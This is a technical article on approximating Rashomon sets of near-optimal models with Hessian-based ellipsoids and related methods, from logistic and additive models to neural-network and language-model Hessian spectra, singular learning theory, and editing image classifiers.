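An ellipsoid can also be used only to guide the search for near-optimal models. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* draws regression weights from a normal distribution centred on the best model and keeps only those whose loss is within about 5% of the lowest. The distribution's covariance matrix is that of the estimated weights, multiplied by a random factor. Without that factor, the draws would stay too close to the centre. The covariance matrix for n cases is roughly H⁻¹/n, so a draw's loss would exceed the minimum by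 about d/(2n) on average. For two weights and 1,000 applicants that is 0.001, a twentieth of the lender's tolerance. A badly shaped distribution wastes draws and can under-represent parts of the set, but the sample still contains no bad models because the loss of every draw is checked.

### Ellipsoids from boundary points

If the loss is convex, one can compute points on the boundary of the true set exactly. Skaf and Boyd choose a direction y and find the near-optimal θ that maximizes yᵀθ. This θ lies on the boundary, and the whole set lies on one side of the hyperplane through it perpendicular to y. Repeating this for many directions gives an inner polyhedron with the points as its corners and an outer polyhedron bounded by the hyperplanes. The true set lies between the two.

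They then offer three ellipsoids. The simplest takes its shape from the covariance matrix of the points and its size from a rule such as enclosing 95% of them. The second is the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the points. It extends beyond the set wherever the set isn't shaped like an ellipsoid, but it can miss a part that bulges out between two points. The third is the largest ellipsoid inside the outer polyhedron. It mostly errs by leaving out parts of the set, but it can also cross the set's boundary because the outer polyhedron is larger than the set. So neither of the last two gives a strict bound.

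The inner and outer ellipsoids can differ enormously in volume. If the loss is made of flat pieces, for example, the true set could be a square. The largest circle inside a square has 79% of the square's area, and the smallest circle around it has 157%. In 20 dimensions, the largest ball inside a cube fills about one part in 40 million of the cube's volume, and the smallest ball around it is about 250,000 times as large as the cube. Smooth losses give rounder sets and smaller gaps, at least for small tolerances.

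Which error is preferable depends on how the ellipsoid will be used. Someone who will deploy a model from it wants the ellipsoid to lie inside the Rashomon set, so that every model in it is near-optimal. Someone who wants to say that *all* near-optimal models have some property needs the ellipsoid to contain the whole set.

The drawback is computing time. For their example with 30 coefficients, Skaf and Boyd used 1,000 boundary points, each of which required solving a separate optimisation problem. The covariance ellipsoid and the smallest enclosing ellipsoid were very similar. Both were so stretched that, in each, the five longest half-lengths added up to more than the other 25 combined.

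No single ellipsoid fits well if the set is bent or in several pieces. *Approximating evidence via bounded harmonic means*, a paper on Bayesian statistics, uses many small ellipsoids to cover the region where the probability is above a threshold. It takes 5–10% of the sampled points as possible centres, starting with the most probable. From each centre, the first axis points towards the nearest point outside the region, and the other axes are perpendicular to it. Each axis's half-length is set by searching along it for the point where the probability drops to the threshold. Such a cover could follow a curved Rashomon set, with the loss ceiling as the threshold, but the simple range formulas for one ellipsoid would no longer describe the whole set.

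### The largest ellipsoid for an additive model

Zhong and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of these shapes on real data, first released as *Understanding and Exploring the Whole Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023). A *generalised additive model* predicts an outcome by adding up one curve per feature. Here each curve is a staircase that splits a feature such as age into ranges, or bins, and gives each bin a height. The heights are the parameters θ. "Sparse" means the staircases have few steps.

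The loss is the logarithmic loss plus penalties on large heights and on the number of steps. When the positions of the steps are fixed, the loss is smooth and convex, so the Rashomon set is convex. Zhong and colleagues look for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it.

Write the ellipsoid as the set of θ with (θ−c)ᵀQ(θ−c) ≤ 1, where c is the centre and the matrix Q determines the shape and size. They choose c and Q to minimise

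det(Q)^(1/(2d)) + C × average of max(L(θ) − L(θ̂) − ε, 0),

where the average is over models drawn at random from the ellipsoid and C is a fixed positive number. The eigenvalues of Q are 1/aᵢ², so the first term is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the half-lengths, and making it small makes the ellipsoid large. The second term is a penalty for models that exceed the tolerance. The starting point is the Hessian ellipsoid, with c = θ̂ and Q = H/(2ε).

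Each random model has the form c + Q^(−½)v, where v is a random point in a ball of radius 1, so the optimiser can improve c and Q by gradient steps. If a model's loss is too high, these steps adjust the centre and shape to reduce it.

The resulting ellipsoid is only approximately inscribed in the true set. When an ellipsoid starts to protrude from the set, few of its models are outside and each exceeds the tolerance by very little, so the penalty is almost zero at first and smaller than the gain from the added size. For any finite C, the best solution therefore protrudes slightly, and a larger C reduces the protrusion.

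### Precision at equal volume

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on four data sets: criminal records (COMPAS), credit applications (FICO), diabetes diagnoses and intensive-care records (MIMIC-II). They compared the optimised ellipsoid with the plain Hessian ellipsoid, a sphere, and a bootstrap ellipsoid, which is built from the spread of the heights when the model is refitted to many random resamples of the data. They gave all four shapes the same volume, drew 10,000 models from each, and measured *precision*, the share of those models that were near-optimal.

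The optimised ellipsoid did best, followed by the Hessian ellipsoid, which beat the sphere and the bootstrap. This is encouraging for methods that skip the extra optimisation, such as *ElliCE* and the image classifiers of Donnelly and colleagues, though neither uses additive models.

Without equal volumes, the comparison would have measured mostly size. If the loss is exactly quadratic and an ellipsoid has the right shape but is 5% too long in every direction, its precision in d dimensions is 1/1.05^d, which is 91% for two parameters but only 38% for 20. A very small ellipsoid can have 100% precision whatever its shape.

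When the ellipsoids have equal volumes, the one with the highest precision also covers the largest share of the true set, because the share an ellipsoid covers is its precision times its volume, divided by the volume of the true set.

But rescaling removes any error in the Hessian ellipsoid's size, so the test supports the directions and proportions of its axes but does not check their half-lengths, √(2ε/λᵢ).

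In these tests, the Hessian ellipsoid improved as the tolerance grew, which is hard to reconcile with the Taylor expansion. The expansion gets less accurate further from θ̂, so the ellipsoid should do best at small tolerances. The one-parameter model follows this expected pattern. If we give the Hessian interval the same length as the true set, its precision falls from 99% at ε = 0.0005 to 98% at 0.005 and 93% at 0.05.

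Zhong and colleagues give no reason for the opposite trend, and I don't think we can identify one from their test. Precision at two tolerances is comparable only if the ellipsoid is the same size relative to the true set at both. In 20 dimensions, making an oversized ellipsoid 2% shorter along every axis, relative to the true set, could raise its precision by almost half. Ruling this out requires the volume of the true set, which is very hard to compute with so many parameters. For now, the result is a poor reason to trust the Hessian ellipsoid more at large tolerances.

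### Merging steps by slicing

Each ellipsoid describes only staircases with the same fixed step positions. A user can simplify the model by giving two neighbouring bins the same height, which merges them. This restricts the ellipsoid to a flat slice, which is also an ellipsoid.

Suppose the lender now predicts default from credit use alone, with a staircase of three bins. Each applicant falls into only one bin, so the Hessian is diagonal. Each entry is the bin's share of applicants times p(1−p). With ε = 0.01 she gets:

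| Credit use | Share of applicants | Best height | Curvature | Half-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58% | −0.5 | 0.136 | 0.38 |
| High | 40% | 0.6 | 0.092 | 0.47 |
| Very high | 2% | 0.2 | 0.005 | 2.01 |

Oddly, the best model predicts less risk for very high use than for high use. By the formula for the least extra loss, giving both bins the same height adds 0.4² / (2(1/0.092 + 1/0.005)), or about 0.0004, to the loss. That is 4% of her tolerance, so she can merge the bins. That leaves the slice a tolerance of 0.0096 for all other changes.

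In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, slicing took less than 0.001 seconds, while optimising a new ellipsoid for the merged model took between 300 and 1,100 seconds. The difference matters because a model with just 20 places where neighbouring bins could merge has over a million simpler versions. Slicing would cover all of them in less than 18 minutes, while separate optimisations would take roughly 10 to 37 years.

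The slice is usually not the largest ellipsoid that would fit the merged model's own Rashomon set. Merging removes a step and its penalty, so the rest of the loss can rise further before the total exceeds the limit. Unless the user adds the saved penalty to the tolerance, the slice therefore tends to leave out some models that belong in the set.

The lender's table also shows why a surprising step may mean little. The height for very high use can move by about 2 in either direction, because only 2% of applicants are in that bin and their predictions contribute little to the average loss. Zhong and colleagues found a similar case in the intensive-care data. PFratio is the pressure of oxygen in a patient's arterial blood divided by the share of oxygen in the air they breathe, and its curve has a sudden jump. The curve jumped down at that point in 7,012 of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid.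 Few patients fall in that bin, so the data hardly determine which way the curve should go. A doctor who saw only the best model could easily mistake the jump for a medical finding.

### How important can a feature be?

A feature's importance also varies over the Rashomon set. Zhong and colleagues measure it by the average size of the feature's contribution, which is the sum of πₖ|θₖ| over its bins, where πₖ is the share of cases in bin k. If we fix the sign of each θₖ, this is a weighted sum of the parameters, and the range formula for aᵀθ gives its maximum over the ellipsoid. The largest of these maxima over all combinations of signs is the feature's greatest possible importance. With six bins there are only 64 combinations. Finding the minimum is a convex problem, which standard software can solve. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*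 (2026) classes this work as "enumeration-free" because it finds extreme members of the set without listing the others.

Dong and Rudin use a different measure, the factor by which the loss grows when one scrambles the feature's values. A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature. They call the set of importance values for all models in the Rashomon set the *variable importance cloud*, and estimate it by sampling models from their ellipsoid.

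One of their data sets records whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop:

| Feature | Lowest importance | Highest importance |
|---|---|---|
| Never drinks coffee | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Has no urgent destination | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Coffee shop is on the way | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Coupon expires in one day | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Sunny weather | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every near-optimal model found relies on whether the person drinks coffee, but some don't use the expiry date. An analyst who distrusts the answers about urgency, because nobody in the survey was really in a hurry, can choose the model that relies on them least. This choice lowers the importance of urgency from 1.10 in the best model to 1.06 and raises the loss by about 3%.

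The cloud also shows how features replace each other. In the records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, Dong and Rudin found logistic models that predicted reoffending well without using race. The importance of race reached about 1.05 and that of prior convictions about 1.13, but not in the same model. When the importance of race was near its maximum, that of prior convictions was between about 1.025 and 1.075. ProPublica had concluded from one linear model that the COMPAS score depends on race. Dong and Rudin argue that a single model can't support this conclusion, since another might fit as well without race. Their experiment is only indirect evidence for this argument, because its models predict reoffending rather than the COMPAS score.

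Even when the Rashomon set is exactly an ellipsoid, the importance cloud may not be. For linear regression, the importance of feature j, measured as a difference in loss, is

2Cov(Y, Xⱼ)θⱼ − 2 Σ Cov(Xₖ, Xⱼ)θₖθⱼ,

where the sum is over all other features k. If the features are uncorrelated, the second term disappears and the cloud is an ellipsoid. Otherwise the products θₖθⱼ bend it. In Dong and Rudin's examples with two features, an ellipse was close to the true cloud at a correlation of 0.2 but far from it at 0.5.

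### Editing a model

The ellipsoid also lets a user quickly search for a model with a particular property. A common request is that a curve never goes down, for example that predicted risk never falls as credit use rises. For a staircase, this means θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ θ₃ and so on. The computer minimises (θ−c)ᵀQ(θ−c) subject to these inequalities, which is a standard quadratic program. If the minimum is at most 1, the solution is a model in the ellipsoid that meets the request; otherwise, the ellipsoid contains no such model. For the lender's three bins, the solution gives high and very high use the same height of 0.58, which is close to the original 0.6 because the bin with that height has far more applicants.

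A user can also draw the curve they want. If the requested model θ_r lies outside the ellipsoid, Zhong and colleagues project it to the closest model inside. Along each axis, the projection divides the requested move from the centre by 1 + ν/aᵢ², where ν is the same for every axis and just large enough to bring the model to the edge. A long axis has a large aᵢ, so the user keeps more of the requested change in the soft directions than in the stiff ones.

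Suppose the lender returns to her two-weight model and asks to raise the first weight by 0.2 without changing the second. That is more than the ellipse allows. Shortening the move until it fits would raise the first weight by 0.089. Projecting it onto the ellipse instead raises the first weight by 0.122 and lowers the second by 0.047, which is closer to her request.

These answers apply to the ellipsoid, which only approximates the true set. If the ellipsoid leaves out part of the true set, a request may fail even though some near-optimal model could satisfy it. The ellipsoid may also include models that are not good enough, but calculating the true loss of any model it yields reveals this at once.

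### Samplers that need no ellipsoid

Some newer methods don't use an ellipsoid, so they can handle models and losses that have no useful Hessian. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) samples predictions instead of parameters. It represents a model as a list that records, for each person, whether the model reverses the baseline's prediction. Almost all random lists make too many errors, so the method uses *Gibbs sampling*, which starts from the baseline and goes through the list one person at a time. If reversing the baseline's prediction for that person would keep the model within the tolerance, the method reverses it with probability one half. If reversing it would exceed the tolerance, the method keeps the baseline's prediction.

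In the long run, the method is equally likely to sample any list of predictions within the tolerance, so the samples show what a typical member of the set looks like. The paper's experiments used 10,000 iterations to get 950 samples for each data set and tolerance. The method needs no derivatives, so it works for error rates as well as smooth losses. However, a list of predictions may not match any logistic regression or staircase model that the lender could deploy.

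For neural networks, one option is *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a trained network while it makes predictions. Each random choice gives a slightly different model. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) recommends dropout because it is much faster than training new networks or searching for changes to the weights. The resulting models are likely, but not certain, to be near-optimal, so the loss of each one still needs to be checked.

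The most general of these samplers, presented in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024), works with any model and any loss. It leaves the trained model unchanged and alters its inputs. For example, multiplying a feature by 1.2 before it enters the trained model creates a new model that relies on that feature differently. The method alters one feature at a time, in steps, and records the resulting models until the loss reaches the tolerance.

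They compared it with Dong and Rudin's ellipsoid, with TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists all good decision trees, and with two ways of sampling neural networks. On the COMPAS data, TreeFARMS found the widest total range of feature importance but needed over 20,000 trees at a tolerance of 10%. The new sampler came second with far fewer models. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, a 2026 paper by the same authors, reports ranges at least as wide as those of TreeFARMS with up to about 100 times fewer models.

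The ellipsoid did less well in the 2024 comparison. At a tolerance of 1%, it produced no valid models for the credit data or for a set of breast cancer diagnoses. This is weak evidence about its shape, because Li and colleagues measured the tolerance from the best model of any kind, and a logistic regression may not come within 1% of a neural network. The ellipsoid's range of importance is stronger evidence, since it did not generally widen as the tolerance increased. The true range usually widens and can't narrow, because a larger Rashomon set contains the smaller one. The random draws probably missed the extreme models.

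Moving along one feature at a time can also narrow the range that the search finds for each weight. In a logistic regression, multiplying the first feature by 1.2 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 1.2 and leaving the other weights alone. The search therefore finds only how far a weight can move while the others are fixed, and it can often move further when they change too.

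## What happens to the ellipsoid in a neural network?

Logistic regression and additive models with fixed steps have a convex loss, so an ellipsoid around their minimum at least covers the right region. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of *hidden units*, each of which sums the previous layer's outputs using its own weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The loss is not convex in these weights, and at a typical minimum many of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero or very close to it. The ellipsoid's half-length √(2ε/λᵢ) is then infinite or very large in those directions.

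### Why so many directions are flat

A dataset can't determine more parameters than it has measurements. Suppose a network with a million weights fits the prices of 10,000 houses perfectly. For squared error, the Hessian at this fit is a sum of 10,000 terms, one per house, and each term adds curvature in only one direction, so at least 990,000 eigenvalues are zero. This count can't be the whole explanation, though, because many language models train on far more words than they have weights.

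Some flat directions come from the network's design. Many networks use the *ReLU* function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the input of a ReLU unit doubles its output, so doubling all the weights into the unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Each hidden unit therefore adds at least one direction of zero curvature. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) describes the same effect for whole layers, where the predictions stay the same as long as the layers' scaling factors multiply to one.

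Hidden units are also interchangeable. Swapping two units of a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the network's output, so a layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. These orderings are usually separate points in parameter space, so they multiply the number of minima but don't flatten any of them. The exception is when two units have the same incoming weights. The network can then shift outgoing weight from one unit to the other without changing the loss, as with the lender who entered credit use twice.

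### Equal models with unequal curvature

Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the predictions alone but changes the curvature. The smallest possible example has one input x and one hidden unit, with incoming weight θ₁ and outgoing weight θ₂. Its prediction is θ₂ × max(0, θ₁x). If the only training case is x = 1 with the outcome 1, half the squared error is

L = ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)²

for positive θ₁. Every positive pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimiser, and all these pairs define the same function. They lie along a curved valley, where the Hessian is [[θ₂², 1], [1, θ₁²]], with eigenvalues 0 and θ₁² + θ₂².

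| Weights (θ₁, θ₂) | Largest eigenvalue | Half-length across the valley, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.141 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.097 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100 | 0.020 |

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this symmetry to turn a deep ReLU network into equivalent ones at arbitrarily sharp minima. They were arguing against a popular explanation that networks do well on new data because training finds flat minima. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) similarly proves that, in networks with no nonlinear function, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian can be arbitrarily large if one layer's weights are small enough.

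So the size of the ellipsoid depends partly on which of many equivalent copies training happened to reach. Standardising the features made the lender's axes comparable but doesn't help here, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are already in the same units.

The zero eigenvalue is also misleading. At (1, 1) it belongs to the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, so the ellipsoid extends without limit in that direction. But the valley curves away from this straight line. At distance s along the line, the loss is s⁴/8, which reaches 0.02 at a distance of only 0.63.

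### Measured spectra

A network with 168 million weights has a Hessian with 28 quadrillion entries, which would take up about 113 petabytes, so researchers never write it down. They can multiply the Hessian by any vector with about as much computation as two gradient calculations, and the *Lanczos method* combines many such products into an estimate of the *spectrum*, the full range of eigenvalues.

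*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 products per spectrum on a language model of this size, enough to resolve eigenvalues a million times smaller than the largest. Earlier work on image classifiers had found many small eigenvalues and a few large ones, about as many as there were classes. A language model's "classes" are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and this model had 8,192 of them. In two of the three training set-ups, a gap separated roughly that many large eigenvalues from the rest.

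Below this group the eigenvalues fall smoothly. In the part of the tail that Meterez and colleagues could measure, the i-th largest is roughly proportional to 1/i^0.65, so the ellipsoid's half-lengths keep growing from one axis to the next. No gap separates the directions that the data constrain from those they leave free, so an analyst who wants to keep only the constrained ones has no natural cutoff. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, had the same difficulty with Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. For each of its 144 components separately, they estimated how many directions had a curvature above some threshold. In the lower part of the threshold range, reducing the threshold a hundredfold raised the count about sixteenfold.

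Some of the Hessian's eigenvalues are negative. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) made the first spectral estimate for a language model with over 100 billion parameters, OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model. They found very large negative eigenvalues, so the weights are not at a minimum of the measured loss. They call the result indicative because they measured the loss on a standard collection of Wikipedia text rather than on OpenAI's undisclosed training data, and used only ten Lanczos steps. But Meterez and colleagues also found negative eigenvalues in a model they trained themselves.

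If H has a negative eigenvalue, the quadratic approximation falls without limit in some direction, so the set ½δᵀHδ ≤ ε is not an ellipsoid. The usual substitute for H is the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, which has no negative eigenvalues. It is computed by treating the network's outputs as linear in the weights near the current point. It equals the Hessian when the loss is squared error and the fit is perfect, but otherwise it leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs.

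Computing a separate Hessian for each layer avoids handling the very large full matrix, but it ignores the entries that couple different layers. Granziol and Juarev tested the effect of this omission by multiplying the full and layer-by-layer Hessians by the same random vector. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the average cosine between the two results was 0.31, an angle of about 72 degrees. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model that they had tuned to write code, the results were almost unrelated. Where the Hessian is positive definite, ellipsoids built layer by layer give ranges that are too narrow because the other layers can't adjust, as with the lender's fixed margins.

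### How far does the quadratic hold?

Meterez and colleagues also tested whether a quadratic loss predicts the course of training. At various points, they replaced the true loss with a quadratic built from the Gauss–Newton matrix, let the optimiser continue on the quadratic, and measured how much the true loss fell. With batches of 64 text sequences, the quadratic's error exceeded 10% almost immediately when they switched halfway through training. When they switched after 90% of training, the quadratic stayed accurate for another 8.4% of the total training budget.

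This is good evidence that the loss is close to quadratic late in training, but only along the path the optimiser takes. The evidence doesn't cover the far ends of the soft axes, where an ellipsoid is most likely to be wrong.

The results for Pythia-1B are similarly limited, because random directions reveal little about the softest axes. Ji and colleagues moved one component's weights in random directions by about 2.5% of a typical weight, and the average rise in loss matched the quadratic to within 0.04%. At 20%, the model's predictions stayed nearly unchanged under every random move for only about half of the components they tested.

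### A minimum where the Hessian is zero

In the valley example, the Hessian at least gave the right width and the right initial direction. At some minima it contains no information at all. Take

L = θ₁²θ₂²,

which is the squared error of a network that multiplies its input, 1, by θ₁ and then by θ₂ when the correct output is 0. Only one of the weights has to be zero, so the minimisers are the two coordinate axes. The near-optimal set contains every point where |θ₁θ₂| ≤ √ε. It is a cross with curved edges, whose four arms get thinner as they extend outward. With ε = 0.02, the arm along the θ₁ axis reaches 0.141 to either side at θ₁ = 1, and 0.014 at θ₁ = 10.

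The Hessian is

H = [[2θ₂², 4θ₁θ₂], [4θ₁θ₂, 2θ₁²]].

At (1, 0), the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and 2, so the ellipsoid is an infinite strip that extends 0.141 to either side of the θ₁ axis. This width is correct at (1, 0), but the strip is too wide further out and too narrow near the centre, and it leaves out nearly all of the two arms along the θ₂ axis.

At the origin, every entry of H is zero. The condition ½δᵀHδ ≤ ε becomes 0 ≤ ε, which is true for all weights, so the "ellipsoid" is the whole plane. It includes (1, 1), where the loss is 50 times the tolerance ε.

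The number of zero eigenvalues can exceed the dimension of the set of minimisers. At the origin, the Hessian has two zero eigenvalues, but the minimisers form a pair of lines, which has dimension one.

### The volume of a set that isn't an ellipsoid

*Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes such sets by how fast their volume shrinks as the tolerance does. For a smooth enough loss (it has to be analytic) and a bounded region around the minimum, the volume for small ε is approximately

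c × ε^k × (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, k is the *learning coefficient* and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Most papers write λ for k. If the Hessian is positive definite, then k = d/2 and m = 1, as Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, explain, and the formula is just the ellipsoid's volume. In that case the eigenvalues determine the constant c, whereas at a degenerate minimum the volume depends mainly on k and m, a contrast that *From Global to Local* (2025) uses to test sampling methods.

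We can work out the law for the cross by hand. Restrict both weights to between −1 and 1 and consider the quarter where both are positive. If θ₁ is below √ε, θ₂ can take any value up to 1. If θ₁ is larger, θ₂ can go only up to √ε/θ₁. Adding these up over all θ₁ gives √ε + √ε log(1/√ε), so the whole area is

4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

Hence k = ½ and m = 2. The area is 1.67 at ε = 0.02 and 0.30 at ε = 0.0002.

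| Loss | Near-optimal set | k | Area after cutting ε from 0.02 to 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁² + θ₂² | Disc | 1 | 1/100 |
| θ₁² + θ₂⁴ | Stretched oval | ¾ | about 1/32 |
| (θ₁ + θ₂)² | Strip | ½ | about 1/10 |
| θ₁²θ₂² | Cross | ½ | about 1/5.6 |

The strip is an example from Ji and colleagues, who also give the rule behind the oval. A direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds ½ to k, one in which it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and one in which it stays constant adds nothing. The cross has no such separate directions at its centre, so its formula needs the logarithm.

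A smooth, invertible change of parameters can change the Hessian's eigenvalues but not k. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites Lau and others for the invariance of k. But k can't be computed directly from a matrix, as eigenvalues can. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), finding its exact value is generally difficult and requires separate mathematics for each kind of model.

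For large networks, researchers estimate k by sampling. They draw random weights, favouring those with low loss and those close to the trained weights, and measure the average rise in loss. If the volume grows as ε^k, this average is about k divided by the strength of the preference for low loss.

Urdshals and colleagues estimated k for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the estimates with how coarsely they could round the weights. More room around the trained weights allows coarser rounding. They measured this by the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number increased almost linearly with the estimated k, with an R² of 0.98 over the checkpoints they included in the fit. They caution that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

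Results from Ji and colleagues support this caution. With the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was exploring a region far larger than any sensible Rashomon set. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the sample reflected little except the pull. The spectrum also has no gap, so the number of directions that matter depends on the tolerance. Current estimates of k are therefore more useful for comparing stages of training than for calculating the volume at, say, ε = 0.01. Even an exact k would not give the axes, so it couldn't replace the ellipsoid for finding the range of a weight or a prediction.

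### Damping sets the length of the flat axes

The simplest way to get a finite ellipsoid is *damping*, which replaces H with H + αI for some small positive α. *ElliCE* does this for its neural networks. Damping adds α to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors alone, so the half-lengths become √(2ε/(λᵢ + α)). With ε = 0.02:

| Eigenvalue of H | No damping | α = 0.001 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
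| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.60 |
| 0 | infinite | 6.3 | 0.63 |

Damping hardly affects the stiff axis, but the half-length of the flat one becomes √(2ε/α), which depends only on values the analyst chooses. With 1,000 flat directions, raising α from 0.001 to 0.1 reduces the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of 10^1000.

In the one-unit network, a poor choice of α can make the ellipsoid far too long. At the minimiser (1, 1), α = 0.1 gives the axis a half-length of 0.63, which happens to be exactly how far the true set extends along that line. With α = 0.001, one end of the axis is at about (5.5, −3.5), where the loss is 200, or 10,000 times the tolerance. At the other end, the hidden unit is switched off and the loss is 0.5, or 25 times the tolerance.

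Some answers hardly depend on α. The network's prediction for x = 1 is θ₁θ₂, whose gradient at (1, 1) has no component along the flat direction. The damped ellipsoid gives this prediction a range of 1 ± 0.200 with α = 0.001 and 1 ± 0.195 with α = 0.1, close to the true range of 0.8 to 1.2. Repeating the calculation with several values of α shows whether the data or the damping determines a prediction's range. The range comes from the data if it hardly changes and from the damping if it grows like 1/√α.

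*Hessian and Basin volume*, an online introduction to the subject, suggests two principled ways to choose α. One is to base it on weight decay, a training technique that acts like a ridge penalty. If the loss that defines the Rashomon set includes such a penalty, the extra curvature is part of that loss. The other is to base it on σ, the typical size of the random weights at the start of training, on the grounds that regions much further out hardly matter. The post recommends adding roughly 1/σ². With ε = 0.02, though, this makes the ellipsoid's half-length in flat directions only 0.2σ. A half-length of σ requires α = 2ε/σ².

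A reader of the post suggested dropping the flat directions and computing the volume in the remaining ones. The author objected that this amounts to giving each flat direction a size of 1, regardless of the scale of the weights. Dropping the flat directions is therefore also an arbitrary choice, though it is less obviously so.

### Separate minima and the paths between them

Two training runs from different random starting weights usually end at different points, and the loss along the straight line between them is often high. In the one-unit network, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss, but the loss halfway between them is 2.05, about 100 times the tolerance. The two minima are still in the same valley, because the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1 joins them and the loss is zero everywhere on it. An analyst who checked only the straight line would conclude that they are in separate valleys.

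In 2018, Timur Garipov and others showed that a simple curve of low loss can often connect two independently trained large networks. The Rashomon set then looks more like a long valley of low loss than a collection of separate bowls, and the tolerance widens the valley a little.

In one small experiment on such a "Rashomon ridge", researchers joined two image classifiers, each with about 270,000 weights, by a smooth curve of low loss. At points along the curve, they multiplied the Hessian by various directions. They expected the product to be zero in the direction of the curve, but it was nonzero, though smaller than in the other directions. They suspected noise. Another possible reason is that the optimisation that finds such a curve makes the loss low along it, but not exactly constant.

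The models along a path can differ in their predictions, not just in their parameters. Garipov and his co-workers found that combining the predictions of several models from a path gave better results than using a single one, which would be impossible if they all made the same predictions. An ellipsoid centred on one end of the path would miss this variety.

The discussion below *Hessian and Basin volume* cites theoretical results that, in ReLU-type networks with many more weights than they need, all global minima belong to one connected set. A contributor there suggests measuring the part of the valley around a given model by using the Hessian across the valley, as before, and testing how far the weights can move along it before the network's behaviour on held-out data changes noticeably. This replaces an arbitrary α with a limit based on behaviour, although someone still has to decide what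 counts as noticeable.

### Freezing everything but the last layer

Most researchers who want a usable ellipsoid compute it for only the last layer of the network. They train the whole network once, freeze every layer except the last, and treat the outputs of the frozen layers as fixed features. With the standard classification loss, the last layer is then a logistic regression, so the loss is convex again. *ElliCE* handles neural networks this way, and Donnelly and colleagues used the method to let people edit image classifiers.

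Their classifiers, called ProtoPNets, compare each image with *prototypes*, which are learned examples such as a particular bird's beak. The frozen layers measure how strongly each prototype resembles some part of the image. The last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of these similarities, and a multiclass version of the logistic function converts the scores to probabilities. Donnelly and colleagues usually accepted any last layer whose loss was at most 10% above the minimum, so ε was a tenth of the minimum loss.

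Even one layer can have a huge Hessian. With 200 classes and 10 prototypes per class, the layer has 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 weights, so its Hessian has 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues say that storing it takes 5.12 terabytes, but the correct unit for that figure is terabits. The Hessian takes 640 gigabytes, which is still far too much for an interactive tool.

Their supplement shows how to sample models without storing this matrix. Moving a distance √(2κε/uᵀHu) along a direction u uses up a share κ of the tolerance, so the only number needed from the Hessian is uᵀHu.

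To calculate it for one image, let z be the list of prototype similarities and h_c the predicted probability of class c. Arrange the 400,000 entries of u in a table U with one row per prototype and one column per class. Then s = Uᵀz lists how much each class's score changes per unit step along u, and the image's contribution simplifies to

uᵀHu = Σ h_c s_c² − (Σ h_c s_c)²,

where both sums run over the classes. This is the variance of the score changes when one picks a class at random according to the predicted probabilities. The average over all images, plus the curvature of any penalty, is the number required. Donnelly and colleagues write the calculation as a product of matrices, the largest of which has four million entries in this example instead of 160 billion.

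Suppose an image has predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes. Along a step that raises only the first score by 1, the loss has a curvature of 0.7 − 0.7² = 0.21, which is the p(1−p) of ordinary logistic regression. The curvature is zero along a step that raises all three scores by 1, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. The Hessian of the unrestricted last layer is therefore also singular. Donnelly and colleagues add a small ridge penalty, which makes it invertible.

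For their experiments they simplified the layer further by letting each prototype count only towards its own class. That leaves 2,000 weights in the example and a Hessian of 16 megabytes. (They print 128, again counting bits.)

### Editing an image classifier

A user may want to delete a prototype that focuses on the background, or to set a minimum weight for a sensible one. Deleting a prototype restricts the ellipsoid to a slice, and setting a minimum leads to a quadratic program, as for the additive models in the previous section. In both cases the other weights adjust. When Donnelly and colleagues deleted one prototype for a seabird called the least auklet, the weight of another rose from 5.0 to 9.0.

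They tested this on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, with six kinds of frozen network for each. Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases. They then deleted up to 100 random prototypes one after another. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly, and no deletion took more than a few seconds. Strictly removing the prototypes and then refitting the last layer also preserved accuracy, but was much slower.

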